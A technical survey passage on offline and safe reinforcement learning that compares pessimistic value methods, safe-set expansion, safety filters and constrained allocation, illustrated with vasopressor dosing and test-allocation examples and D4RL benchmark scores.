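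The deduction depends on proportions, so dose 5 loses 0.9 whether its 5% share represents six patients or six thousand. A count-based penalty would be about 32 times smaller with six thousand patients than with six. Unless the user reduces α as the data grow, CQL keeps penalizing actions even when there is plenty of evidence about them. The deduction also changes during training. Once the new policy gives dose 5 only 5% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the deduction disappears, so training tends to settle on a compromise between higher estimated values and the clinicians' habits.

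Wanjari criticises CQL for the computation it needs to sample unseen actions at every training step. This matters more for continuous actions, such as pump speeds, than for 25 discrete treatments, because a program can sum over all 25. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) include a variant called Guarded CQL in *MedGym*, a simulated benchmark for medical treatment. Guarded CQL also penalises states with little support in the data.

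### Restricting the choice of action

Fujimoto and colleagues' batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) takes the maximum only over actions that resemble recorded ones. A common version for discrete actions excludes any action whose estimated probability is below a set fraction, such as 30%, of the most common action's probability. If dose 5 has a 5% share and the most common dose has 95%, the ratio is about 5%, so BCQ excludes dose 5 however good its results. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a tabular form of the method finds the best policy within the data, but the proof assumes that each action has a single, fixed result, whereas patients can respond differently to the same treatment.

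Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and colleagues proposed in 2021, never evaluates unrecorded actions. It fits the value of a state to the Q-values of the actions recorded there, weighting the squared error by τ where the Q-value is above the fitted value and by 1 − τ where it is below. The fitted value is the ordinary average at τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest of those Q-values as τ approaches 1. For the doses with averages of 0.80 over 900 cases and 0.95 over four, it is 0.801 at τ = 0.5, 0.806 at 0.9 and 0.846 at 0.99. At moderate settings, the four good results have little influence because they are few. But the method does not correct them for luck, and a τ close to 1 brings back the problem of the maximum.

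Wanjari objects that IQL has no explicit way to detect out-of-distribution actions, and adds a penalty that grows with the average distance from a recorded case to its ten nearest neighbours. The penalty is zero for the 30% of cases in the densest regions. The justification depends on true values changing no faster than some fixed rate as the patient's state or the dose changes, so that distance from the data limits the error. Nobody knows that rate for patients, and a small increase in dose may cross a toxicity threshold.

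Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche and colleagues (2019), treats rare actions differently, by copying the behaviour policy's probability for them. The user sets a minimum count, say ten, and an action is rare in a given state if it has fewer cases than that. The new policy assigns the remaining probability to whichever action has the best results among those that meet the minimum. Dose 5, with six cases among 4,006, would keep its probability of 0.15%, so the policy would neither ban it nor favour it on weak evidence. If dose 3 had 500 cases and better results than dose 2, the probability of dose 2 would move to dose 3.

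SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the minimum count. Quadrupling the count halves the margin but leaves more of the behaviour policy's decisions unchanged. A hospital that wants above all to avoid making care worse may prefer this to a guarantee relative to an unknown best policy.

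Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) summarised earlier experiments in which methods that keep the policy near the data did better on nearly expert data, and model-based methods did better on randomly collected data. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, judged that policy constraints had so far seemed to work better in practice than uncertainty estimates alone. Hospital records are usually closer to expert data, but they nearly always include some poor decisions.

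### Penalties in a learned model

Model-based methods train the policy in a simulator fitted to the records and penalise it for entering parts of the simulator that may be wrong. MOPO (Yu and colleagues, 2020) trains several neural networks to predict the next state and subtracts from each reward a multiple of the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. MOReL (Kidambi and colleagues, 2020) classifies a combination of patient state and dose as unknown when the networks' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. If one network predicts that dose 5 will raise blood pressure by 5 points and another predicts 25, MOReL may classify that combination as unknown, and the simulated stay then ends with a large negative reward.

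MOPO's guarantee has the same form as the three-step argument above. If the penalty is at least as large as the model's error, the learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice the penalty that the other policy would accumulate. For MOReL, the shortfall depends on how soon the best policy would reach the unknown region. Neither proof shows that error estimates from neural networks are correct, and networks trained on the same six patients can agree closely and all be wrong.

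In their method POLAR, Zhang and colleagues fit a separate model for each decision stage k and replace the estimated reward with

r̃ₖ(h, a) = r̂ₖ(h, a) − cₖ · Γₖ(h, a)

where h is the patient's history so far and Γₖ is an upper bound, with high probability, on the L1 error of the predicted next state. The proof sets cₖ to the sum of the largest possible rewards from stage k onwards, because a wrong prediction can put all of them at risk. The guarantee covers the final policy that the algorithm returns, whereas many earlier results covered the average policy during training or the best policy that an ideal optimiser would find.

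If the next state is a linear function of known features plus noise, POLAR's shortfall is of order K²√(log n)/√n for n patients and K stages. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order K²/√n on every problem of this kind. If the number of stages doubles, POLAR therefore needs about sixteen times as many patients to guarantee the same accuracy. The data need only cover the histories that the best policy would produce.

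POLAR can also use a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that predicts from similar past cases and gives an uncertainty estimate for each prediction. This flexibility requires more data. In one setting the theory allows, the error falls with the fourth root of the number of patients, so halving it takes sixteen times as many patients, rather than the four times as many needed when error falls with the square root.

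Robust Markov decision processes make caution part of the planning problem. Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the approach in 2005. The planner specifies a set U(s, a) of possible next-state probabilities and assumes the worst of them:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in U(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′)V(s′)

Suppose a dose leads to a stable state worth 0.9 with probability 80%, and otherwise to a worse state worth 0.4, so its expected value is 0.80. If U contains every distribution within an L1 distance of 0.2, the worst of them shifts 10 percentage points of probability to the worse state, and the expected value falls to 0.75. If the two states were equally good, the same uncertainty would not lower the value. A penalty like POLAR's is the same in both cases, because it multiplies the uncertainty by the largest possible reward.

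The set U can also allow for a population shift, such as a new hospital, or a simulation gap, such as a worn valve. Penalties that shrink as records accumulate cannot do this, since more data from the old hospital provide no information about the new one. The drawback is that the standard robust method assumes the worst case separately in every state. In the previous section, a model that misplaced 1% of the probability at each of 18 decisions could be wrong by up to 18 percentage points of survival. A robust planner acts as if it will lose all 18 points, although real errors would probably cancel in part.

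### Whether pessimism is the best rule

Pessimism has no particular advantage if the only aim is to limit the worst possible loss. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied single decisions with a fixed number of records for each action in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They compared rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty, ignore uncertainty, or add a margin. All of these rules are minimax optimal up to constant factors, so no other rule has a worst-case loss of a smaller order.

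The two doses from the first example show why. The common dose has a true average close to 0.80, but the rare dose's average is uncertain because there are only four cases. A pessimist who keeps to the common dose loses 0.15 if the rare dose's true average is 0.95, and an optimist who switches loses 0.15 if it is 0.65, so their worst-case losses are the same.

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove the seemingly contradictory result that choosing the highest average can fail badly, but they consider only problems in which the best action is well recorded. In their example, it makes up at least 91% of the data. Xiao and colleagues allow any action to be the best, including one with hardly any records. The disagreement is about which problems a learner should prepare for. Where experienced clinicians or operators usually choose well, Rashidinejad and colleagues' assumption is more plausible, and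 pessimism has an advantage. Xiao and colleagues offer a similar defence of pessimism. If rules are judged by a standard that allows larger losses in problems where the best policy's value is hard to estimate from the data, pessimistic rules are optimal and the others are not.

Defenders can add that the two mistakes are not equally acceptable. Wrongly keeping the common dose leaves patients with results that the hospital already knows, while wrongly switching exposes them to a new harm. This judgement about harm does not follow from any theorem, and it is weaker where current practice is poor. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value is high. If the hospital follows such a policy and later retrains it, the new records will contain few more cases of the rare dose, so the gap in the evidence will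 persist.

*Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) argues against fixing the policy before deployment. Several systems may be consistent with the same records, and observations after deployment help distinguish them. The paper shows that the best policy under this uncertainty generally depends on everything observed since deployment, whereas standard pessimistic methods produce a policy that depends only on the current state.

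Suppose the records suggest that dose 3 is equally likely to have a recovery score of 0.9 or 0.5, while dose 2 has a known score of 0.7. A cautious fixed policy gives dose 2 and scores 0.7. An adaptive policy tries dose 3 once, keeps it if blood pressure responds well, and otherwise returns to dose 2. If the trial lowers the score by 0.02 on average and its result is clear, the adaptive policy averages 0.78.

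Adapting to a patient during treatment helps only if the patient's response is quick and informative and the first attempt does no harm. Blood pressure may respond to a vasopressor within minutes, but survival is known only at the end of the stay, too late to guide that patient's treatment. A policy can also combine adaptation with pessimism by being cautious about irreversible actions and learning from reversible ones. POLAR already takes a patient's history into account, though it learns how to interpret that history only from past records.

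### Choosing the penalty

The guarantees assume a suitable penalty, but the theoretical value is often too cautious to be useful. When the penalty multiplier c is 0, a lower confidence bound picks the action with the highest average reward, and when c is very large, it picks the most frequently recorded action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with a single state, no setting between these extremes is best for every data set. When the best action makes up more than half the records, copying the most common action gives an error that falls exponentially with the number of records. A penalty strong enough to match that rate does worse than necessary when the best action is rarer.

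The conflict disappears for one-step decisions with at least two states, where one pessimistic rule achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. Using it does not require knowing how good the clinicians were. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for sequences of decisions, but they prove it only for parts of the range.

Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty weight in a simulated treatment problem with three decisions, each between two options. The data covered 200 patients, and the behaviour policy chose the better option 75% of the time. A weight of 50 gave the best results among the values tested (0, 5, 10, 50 and 100). The learned policy did worse with no penalty, probably because it fitted noise in limited data, and with a weight of 100 it avoided uncertainty at the expense of reward.

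The best weight depended on the data. When the behaviour policy was right 95% of the time, every positive weight outperformed a weight of zero at every sample size. When it was right 55% of the time, the records covered both options well. In that case, weights of 10 or less did best, and larger ones reduced performance. The differences shrank as the number of patients grew. Each policy's true value was known in the simulation, but a hospital would have to choose the weight without knowing it. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying several weights and choosing one by cross-validation, which for patient records requires off-policy evaluation.

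Abdelwahed and colleagues apply caution when deciding whether to deploy a policy. They train the policy on one part of the data and estimate its value on another. They then compute a lower confidence bound on that value and approve the policy only if the bound exceeds the value of the existing controller. The user chooses the acceptable risk that an approved policy is worse than the existing controller. Each round uses new test data, because a bad policy tested repeatedly on the same cases might eventually pass by luck.

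The bound comes from bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the test records, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each. The bound can miss uncertainty about rare actions. If all six patients on dose 5 survived, every new sample of those six also shows 100% survival, so the interval has zero width. A count-based penalty with c = 0.5 would still deduct 0.20. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe their bound as approximate and note that methods with an exact guarantee need far more data to be informative. Training still requires caution, because a test at the end can reject a bad policy but cannot produce a better one.

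### Pessimism under hidden confounding

All these penalties account for errors from having too few records, but they do not correct records that misrepresent the effect of treatment. Jin and colleagues rule out such records with an assumption they call compliance, which requires that, given the recorded state and action, the reward and the next state follow the true probabilities of the system, whatever happened earlier. Under this assumption, clinicians may choose actions in any way except on the basis of an unrecorded sign that also predicts the outcome.

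In the confounding example of the previous section, recorded survival was 76% on the low dose and 59% on the high dose. If everyone received the same dose, survival would be 62.5% on the low dose and 72.5% on the high dose. With 2,000 records of each dose and a c of 1.63, the pessimistic scores are 72% and 55%. The rule therefore picks the low dose, which is worse, and its supposed lower bound is almost ten points above the true survival rate. With a million records of each dose, the bound rises to nearly 76%, even further from the true rate.

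One option is to widen the margin, for instance with a robust set that allows for hidden illness. In this example, an allowance of 13.5 points would be just enough to cover the true survival rates for both doses. The lower bounds would then be 62.5% for the low dose and 45.5% for the high dose, before any deduction for sampling error. These bounds would be valid, but the rule would still choose the low dose, and survival would be ten points lower than with the high dose. Nor can anyone tell from the records whether 13.5 points is the right allowance.

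## Theory: how unsafe states are excluded

A pessimistic policy can still choose a dangerous action if the action's recorded results are good enough to outweigh the penalty. Other methods rule out certain states regardless of the reward there. Unlike pessimism, these methods require someone to specify in advance which states are unsafe.

### Average limits and strict limits

The standard way to add a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides the reward, the designers define a cost cₜ for each step and a limit d on its expected total. The algorithm then looks for the policy that solves

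maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Suppose the cost is 1 for each four-hour period in which a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low, and the limit is an undiscounted average of 0.2 per patient over three days. A policy under which one patient in five has a single such period and the rest have none just meets the limit. A policy under which 99 patients in 100 have none and the other has dangerously low pressure for all 18 periods does slightly better, averaging 0.18, although that patient probably dies.

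The designers could give long episodes a higher cost, but they would have to decide how many short episodes are as bad as one long one. Training is also a problem, because many algorithms learn to respect the limit by exceeding it. They maximise r − λc and raise the weight λ for as long as the average cost exceeds d. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) observe in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that most guarantees for constrained problems hold only after training has converged or only on average.

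A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation instead of its average cost. The limit can apply to each decision or to the whole course, but a limit on each decision can still allow a high total risk. If every decision carries an independent 0.1% risk, the risk of at least one violation is 1.8% over 18 decisions, but more than 99.9% in a plant that makes hourly decisions for a year. The strictest rule is that the system must never enter an unsafe state, during training or afterwards. With noisy measurements, even this rule can usually hold only with high probability.

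### Why a safe set must include a way to stay safe

A state can be within every limit and still be unsafe if a violation has become unavoidable. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) uses a test problem that behaves like a cart on a track. At each step the position changes by the current velocity, and the controller can change the velocity by at most 2. Suppose the track ends at position 20. A cart at position 15 with velocity 5 is within the limits, but even with full braking it reaches 20 at the next step and 23 at the one after. With velocity 3 it can brake in time, reaching 18 and then 19 before it rolls back.

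A safe set contains only states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits indefinitely. Yang and colleagues apply the same requirement to state-action pairs and call a set of these pairs a feasible zone. For example, at position 15 and velocity 3, the zone includes reducing the velocity by 1 or 2 but not leaving it unchanged. They also assume that the controller cannot avoid a violation by ending the experiment just beforehand. This assumption also holds in intensive care, where stopping a vasopressor is itself an action and may cause blood pressure to collapse.

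People choose the limits that define the safe set. A hospital might define safety as a mean blood pressure of at least 65 millimetres of mercury, a common target in sepsis. A very high vasopressor dose can meet that target while cutting off the blood supply to the fingers or the gut. A policy that provably stays within the safe set could therefore still cause this harm.

### Expanding a known safe set

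If nobody knows where the safe set ends, an algorithm can start from states that are known to be safe and extend the set outwards. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for settings that can be tried in any order, such as the parameters of a controller. Let g(s) be a measure of safety that must not fall below a threshold h, and let l(s′) be a lower confidence bound on g at a setting s′ that the algorithm has already certified. It certifies a new setting s if

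l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two settings, and L is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance. Suppose the lower bound is 5, L is 2 and the threshold is 1. Safety can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it is certain to be at least 1 at every setting up to two units away. Measurements at the new settings may then support further extensions.

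A patient or a vehicle cannot jump from one certified state to another, so SafeMDP (Turchetta et al., 2016) also requires that the agent be able to reach a new state from the certified set and return through certified states. For example, SafeMDP would not certify a flat, safe crater floor if the slope down to it were too steep for a rover to climb back up.

Murali and colleagues keep these conditions in their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, and change how it estimates safety. Earlier methods use Gaussian processes, whose computing cost grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. CoLSafe-MDP takes a weighted average of measurements within a distance λ of each state, and the cost of adding a measurement does not grow with the number already taken. The confidence interval around this average has a half-width of

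Lλ + (a noise term that shrinks as measurements accumulate)

The term Lλ allows for differences in true safety between neighbouring states. In the paper's simulated grid of 400 cells, L is 0.08 and λ is 1. The formula gives a half-width of 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and the half-width can never fall below 0.08.

The algorithm first explores. It looks for certified states that border on states that might be safe, goes to the one with the widest confidence interval, and takes measurements along the way. When every certified state has a narrow enough interval, it stops expanding the set and maximises reward inside it.

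The proof of safety is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. Suppose that every state certified so far is safe, and that the algorithm adds a state s because of a certified neighbour s′. If the confidence bounds are correct, then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ l(s′) − L · ‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

The first step follows from the definition of L, the second from the confidence bound, and the third from the rule for adding states. The new state is therefore safe too, and the agent moves only through certified states. The bounds hold simultaneously for all states and times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the risk does not build up with each step as it does under a per-decision limit. For a δ of 5%, the proof limits the failure probability to 0.006% for each safety estimate and each reward estimate in the 400 cells.

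This approach requires a great deal of exploration. In the worst case, the number of moves is the number of states, times the measurements needed per state, times the length of the longest route between two certified states. With 400 cells, a hundred measurements each and routes of up to 38 moves, the worst case is about 1.5 million moves. A rover or a simulated agent might manage that many, but no patient could. Murali and colleagues expect far fewer moves in practice, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells.

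### What the expansion takes for granted

CoLSafe-MDP needs a safe starting set, a known value of L, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. For an established treatment or plant, current practice may provide the starting set. For a new drug, there may be no dose known to be safe for every patient.

The value of L is harder to justify. If the user assumes 2, as in the earlier example, but the true value is 4, the algorithm would certify a setting two units away even though its safety could be as low as 5 − 8 = −3, below the threshold of 1. If the true value is 2 but the user cautiously assumes 4, the algorithm certifies settings only up to one unit away. With three measurements per state, halving the radius reduces the certified volume by a factor of eight.

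Yang and colleagues study the harder case where the dynamics are also uncertain. Their model assigns each state-action pair a set of possible next states that must include the true one. An action belongs to the feasible zone only if every possible next state also has an action in the zone. Exploration inside the zone reveals the true next states there, and continuity then narrows the possibilities outside it. For example, if one state-action pair leads to position 10 and the Lipschitz constant L is 1.73, a pair one unit away must lead to a state within 1.73 of position 10, so the algorithm can discard all other states. Smaller sets of possible next states allow a larger zone, where exploration provides more data to shrink the sets further. The process repeats until neither the sets nor the zone changes.

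They also prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Once the zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the model becomes more certain about actions outside it. All the data come from inside the zone, so without continuity or a similar assumption, those data would provide no information about what happens outside.

The result can depend sharply on the assumed constant. In the cart problem, the algorithm found the entire true feasible zone with assumed values of 1.73, the true constant, and 1.90. With 2.00, an overestimate of only 16%, it found about 1% of the zone. It found 0.04% when the controller knew the effect of only one action in one state at the start. The coarse grid of whole numbers on which the cart moves may explain part of this abrupt change, but the algorithm also missed nearly half of the true zone in a simulated pendulum at its standard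 settings.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the algorithm finds a useful zone, without going below the true value. But users can't tell from the size of the zone when L has become too low. Yang and colleagues also suggest estimating L from the steepest changes in existing data, which works poorly if safety drops steeply just outside the region the data covers.

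Excluding unsafe states can also reduce performance. Algorithms usually expand the safe zone from its current edge, so Yang and colleagues expect them to miss safe regions that are separated from the starting point by unsafe ones. If doses 1, 2 and 5 are safe but 3 and 4 are not, an algorithm that increases the dose one step at a time will never try dose 5, even if it is the best. Murali and colleagues prove that their final policy is close to optimal, but only compared with policies that stay within the safe and reachable states. With rewards between 0 and 1, a γ of 0.99 and a half-width of 0.10, their guarantee also allows a shortfall of up to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

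### Random transitions

An action that usually leads to a safe state may sometimes lead elsewhere. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, therefore set three conditions for a state. The state must itself be safe. The agent must be able to return from it to the earlier safe set with no chance of leaving the safe region on the way. Every state the agent might land in while trying to reach it must also be safe and allow such a return. If a rover aims for a flat ledge but may skid onto any of four neighbouring cells, all of those cells must be safe and allow a return.

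These conditions suit a finite set of states with a known list of possible outcomes. If disturbances are normally distributed, every action has some chance, however small, of carrying the system outside any bounded region, so no action could meet the conditions. Shinde and colleagues drop the requirement of a safe return for continuous states, including those of the robot arm on which they also tried the method. They say this gives up the guarantee of completing the task, but an agent with no safe way back may also run out of safe actions, like the cart that is going too fast to stop. Patients' responses also vary continuously, so a clinical version would face the same difficulty.

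### Safety filters

Designers can put a safety filter between the policy and the system instead of building safety into the learning algorithm. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if necessary, so designers can use any kind of policy, including an untrained neural network.

A shield is a filter computed from a model with a finite number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues described it for reinforcement learning in 2018. A program first marks all unsafe states. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the safe set, and the shield allows only actions whose possible results are all unmarked. In the cart problem, the procedure would mark position 15 with velocity 5 because it leads to position 20 with a velocity of at least 3, which leads off the track.

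The designers must know every possible result of each action, but they don't need to know the probabilities. Every unmarked state has at least one allowed action by construction. If the system starts in a marked state, no shield can guarantee safety. The same is true if the system reaches a marked state because the model omitted a possible result, and the designers then need some other emergency procedure.

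A control barrier function works with continuous states and does not need a list of them. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If u* is the action that the policy proposes, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u*‖ subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. Suppose a server room must stay below 30 °C, h is 30 minus the temperature, and α(h) is 0.5h per hour. At 26 °C the room may warm by up to 2 degrees an hour, at 29 °C by half a degree, and at 30 °C not at all. A room that starts at 26 °C will still be at least 1.4 degrees below the limit after two hours.

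The designers need to know h and how each action changes it. They must also show that every state has at least one available action that meets the condition. If the room at 29 °C warms by one degree an hour even with the cooling at full power, the optimisation has no solution, and the chosen h is not a valid barrier function for that plant.

An uncertain model can cause the same failure even in a plant with enough cooling power. Suppose the best action at 29 °C would warm the room by an estimated 0.3 degrees an hour, with a margin of error of 0.6. A robust filter has to allow for 0.9 degrees an hour, above the permitted 0.5, so it rejects the action even though it is probably safe. According to *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025), most research deals with this by assuming that a safe backup controller exists.

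Capone and colleagues have the system collect data instead. When no action passes the safety check, the system takes the action that would move it away from the boundary fastest under the most favourable estimate, measures the result and updates the model. They reserve part of the safety margin for this, so exploration starts before the system reaches the boundary. Under assumptions about the dynamics, they prove that the system stays safe with high probability if it starts well inside the safe set and samples frequently enough. Their main simulations, of a car and a quadrotor, sampled 100,000 times a second, and the method sometimes failed at lower frequencies. A clinician who reviews a patient every four hours learns about a drug's effect far more slowly.

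Reachability analysis computes the safe set directly, by asking from which states the best possible control can keep the limits against the worst possible disturbance. Yang and colleagues use a version for discrete states, which resembles the Bellman update:

G(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · max over s′ of min over a′ of G(s′, a′)

Here c(s) is 1 if the state breaks a limit and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all next states possible under the model. If the controller can avoid a violation forever, G is 0. If even the best control leads to a violation after n steps in the worst case, G is γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the cart at position 15 and velocity 5 has G = 0.81, because it leaves the track in two steps whatever the controller does.

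A filter based on this calculation lets the policy act freely inside the safe set and overrides it when a proposed action would lead out of the set. Outside the set no action is safe, but the action with the lowest G delays the violation longest, which may give a human operator time to intervene. Shinde and colleagues point out that classical reachability analysis requires accurate dynamics and predefined limits on disturbances, and is practical only for systems with few dimensions. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million states for three variables and a trillion for six, and an intensive-care record contains dozens of variables.

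All three filters can be too strict. Yang and colleagues argue that filters with hand-designed constraints usually allow an unreasonably small zone, which leaves the policy little room to improve.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

If a policy that never enters unsafe states already exists, an algorithm can learn from its data alone. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), this behaviour policy may be a hand-made controller or a model fitted to safe records. It can perform poorly, but its actions must vary enough to show which ones work better. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* contrasts this approach with limits on average cost, the probability of violation or tail risk, all of which still allow some visits to unsafe states during training.

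Because such data contain no accidents, ordinary Q-learning can overrate untried actions near a hazard. Lim and colleagues counter this by tying the learned policy π to the behaviour policy β:

π(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

The new policy stays close to β when λ is large and depends mostly on the Q-values when λ is small. Suppose β gives dose 2 (Q-value 0.6) in 95% of cases and dose 5 (Q-value 0.8) in 5%. The new policy then gives dose 5 in 28% of cases when λ is 0.1 and in 74% when λ is 0.05.

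This formula gives zero probability to any action that β never takes. If every course of events that β could produce is safe, so is any policy that uses only β's actions. But the published method first mixes a small share of uniformly random choice into β to avoid zeros in the calculation. If that share is 1% and there are five doses, a dose that β never gives enters the formula with a probability of 0.2%. If λ is 0.1 and that dose has an erroneous Q-value of 0.9, against 0.6 for the usual dose, its probability would rise to about 4%. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a small chance of visiting unsafe states remains in practice.

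The assumption about β is also stronger than it looks. Clinicians who choose dose 4 half the time may never have given it three days in a row, yet the argument holds only if such a course is safe, because a new policy could give that course to every patient. Lim and colleagues call the safety assumption "primarily conceptual" and report that an imperfect behaviour policy made the result overly cautious. They ran their tests on two small simulated tasks, FrozenLake and CartPole.

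### Dead ends and secure exploration

Hospital records seldom come from a policy that avoided every unsafe state, because some patients died. Another approach therefore starts from the bad final outcome and defines a dead end as a state from which that outcome follows whatever anyone does next. A patient can reach a dead end long before the outcome, so a rule that avoids only the final event can react too late. Many states are neither dead ends nor safe, because the result still depends partly on treatment and partly on chance.

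Fatemi and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a rule that ties how often a policy may choose an action to how likely the action is to lead to a dead end:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 − P(dead end | s, a)

If an action leads to a dead end with probability 0.8, the policy may choose it with probability at most 0.2. The policy must never choose an action that always leads to a dead end.

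These probabilities are usually unknown, but an algorithm can learn a bound on them from a second decision problem, in which the reward is −1 for a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The optimal Q-value, Q_D(s, a), is the negative of the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome after action a. A policy satisfies the rule if π(a | s) is at most 1 + Q_D(s, a). If the action in the example leads to a dead end in 80% of cases and to a state with a 10% risk in the other 20%, Q_D is −0.82 and the policy can choose that action with probability at most 0.18.

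The rule reduces risk but does not eliminate it. A policy that uses the full allowance of 0.2 has a 16% chance of entering a dead end through this action at one decision. If the same choice arose at each of 18 decisions, the chance of entering a dead end at some point would be 96%. In some of the worst states, no policy can satisfy the rule. If each of five available treatments leads to a dead end with probability 0.9, their caps add up to only 0.5, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1.

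Estimating Q_D from records brings back the problem of sparse data. If all six recorded patients in a state died, the true chance of survival in that state could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. The patients may also have died because nobody tried the right treatment. Fatemi and colleagues later looked for dead ends in sepsis records, and both problems affect how to interpret their results.

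### Exclusion in allocation

When a policy distributes tests, beds or visits, few single decisions lead to disaster, but the same forms of exclusion apply. The simplest is an action mask, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. For example, an agency that tests travellers might bar the policy from turning away anyone with symptoms. The mask must also apply to the maximum over next actions in the Bellman update, or the algorithm will value the current decision as if it could take a forbidden action later.

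A mask based only on the current situation cannot prevent harm that accumulates, such as the repeated refusals that Zhao warns about. A mask can enforce a rule that no district goes without tests for three days in a row only if the state includes the number of days since each district last received tests.

Budget caps limit the resources a policy can use. A cap on average use resembles the constraint in a constrained Markov decision process, but it would allow a laboratory with capacity for 1,000 tests a day to receive 2,000 on one day and none on the next. A daily cap prevents this. A minimum service floor guarantees each group or place a certain amount, regardless of the policy's predictions. With 1,000 tests a day and a floor of 100 at each of five entry points, the policy controls the remaining 500.

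Guaranteeing a daily minimum over time requires a safe set, meaning the states from which every remaining minimum can still be met. Suppose an agency has 10,000 tests for 14 days and has promised at least 500 a day. It can use at most 3,500 on the first day, because it needs 6,500 for the other thirteen. Using 5,000 would meet the first day's minimum but leave too few tests for the rest. The stock left each evening must be at least 500 times the number of days remaining, and an agency that follows this rule every day can always keep its promise. If a delivery fails or the minimums add up to more than the budget, no action satisfies the rule, and somebody has to decide which promise to break first.

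Setting a floor on the number of tests at each entry point can reduce expected detections. If 4% of travellers test positive at one entry point and 0.5% at another, moving 100 tests a day from the first to the second loses 3.5 expected detections a day. But the agency keeps collecting data everywhere, so it can notice when infections rise at the second point.

Tail-risk limits restrict the worst results without forbidding particular actions. Conditional value at risk is the average result in the worst share of cases, for example the worst 5%. The following invented example compares waiting times for a health visit in 100 districts:

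| Policy | Waiting times | Average | Average in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal waits | 10 days in every district | 10 days | 10 days |
| Lowest average | 5 days in 95 districts, 60 days in five | 7.75 days | 60 days |

A limit on the average wait favours the policy that leaves five districts waiting two months, while a limit of 20 days on the worst 5% of districts rules it out. Designers can instead apply the limit to the worst days or seasons, which protects against a bad month rather than the neglect of a particular place, so they have to decide which of these they mean by harm.

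Conditional value at risk is still an average. If four of the five districts waited 50 days and the fifth waited 100, the figure would again be 60. It is also harder to estimate than an ordinary average because it uses only the worst cases. With records from 200 days, an estimate for the worst 5% uses only ten of them.

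## Experiments in simulators

An experiment in a simulator covers only one problem, unlike a theorem, but it lets researchers measure how well the learned policy performs. They first run some policy in the simulator and record its decisions. The learner then trains on this fixed record without access to the simulator. Finally, researchers run the learned policy in the same simulator for many episodes, and its average reward is its true performance, apart from sampling error.

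This design tests for action shift and state shift, since the learned policy may choose rare actions and reach rare states. It leaves out population shift and the simulation gap, because the system is the same in training and testing. It usually leaves out hidden confounding too, because the policy that produced the data used only the recorded information. A hospital faces all of these problems at once, so a good score in a simulator is only partial evidence that a policy will work there.

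### Benchmarks with simulated robots

Much of this work uses D4RL, a collection of data sets that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Its best-known tasks require three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, to run, hop or walk forward. The benchmark scales the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

Early results favoured conservative methods. In simulated robot tests that predate D4RL, Fujimoto and colleagues reported that batch-constrained Q-learning matched or beat the policy that had produced the data, while standard algorithms often failed. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often achieved final returns two to five times those of earlier offline methods, especially on data from a mixture of policies.

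Wanjari ran a more recent comparison on data that a policy generated while it learned from scratch to a middling level. It includes behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions without using the rewards:

| Robot | Behaviour cloning | CQL | IQL | IQL with a distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 28 | 45 | 44 | 43 |
| Hopper | 52 | 83 | 80 | 99 |
| Walker2d | 43 | 78 | 80 | 82 |

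Cloning does badly here because it copies the poor early attempts along with the better ones. The differences between the other methods are less certain. On Hopper, scores for CQL and IQL had a standard deviation of more than 20 points across five training runs. Wanjari's distance penalty raised the average for IQL by 19 points, which is slightly less than two standard errors.

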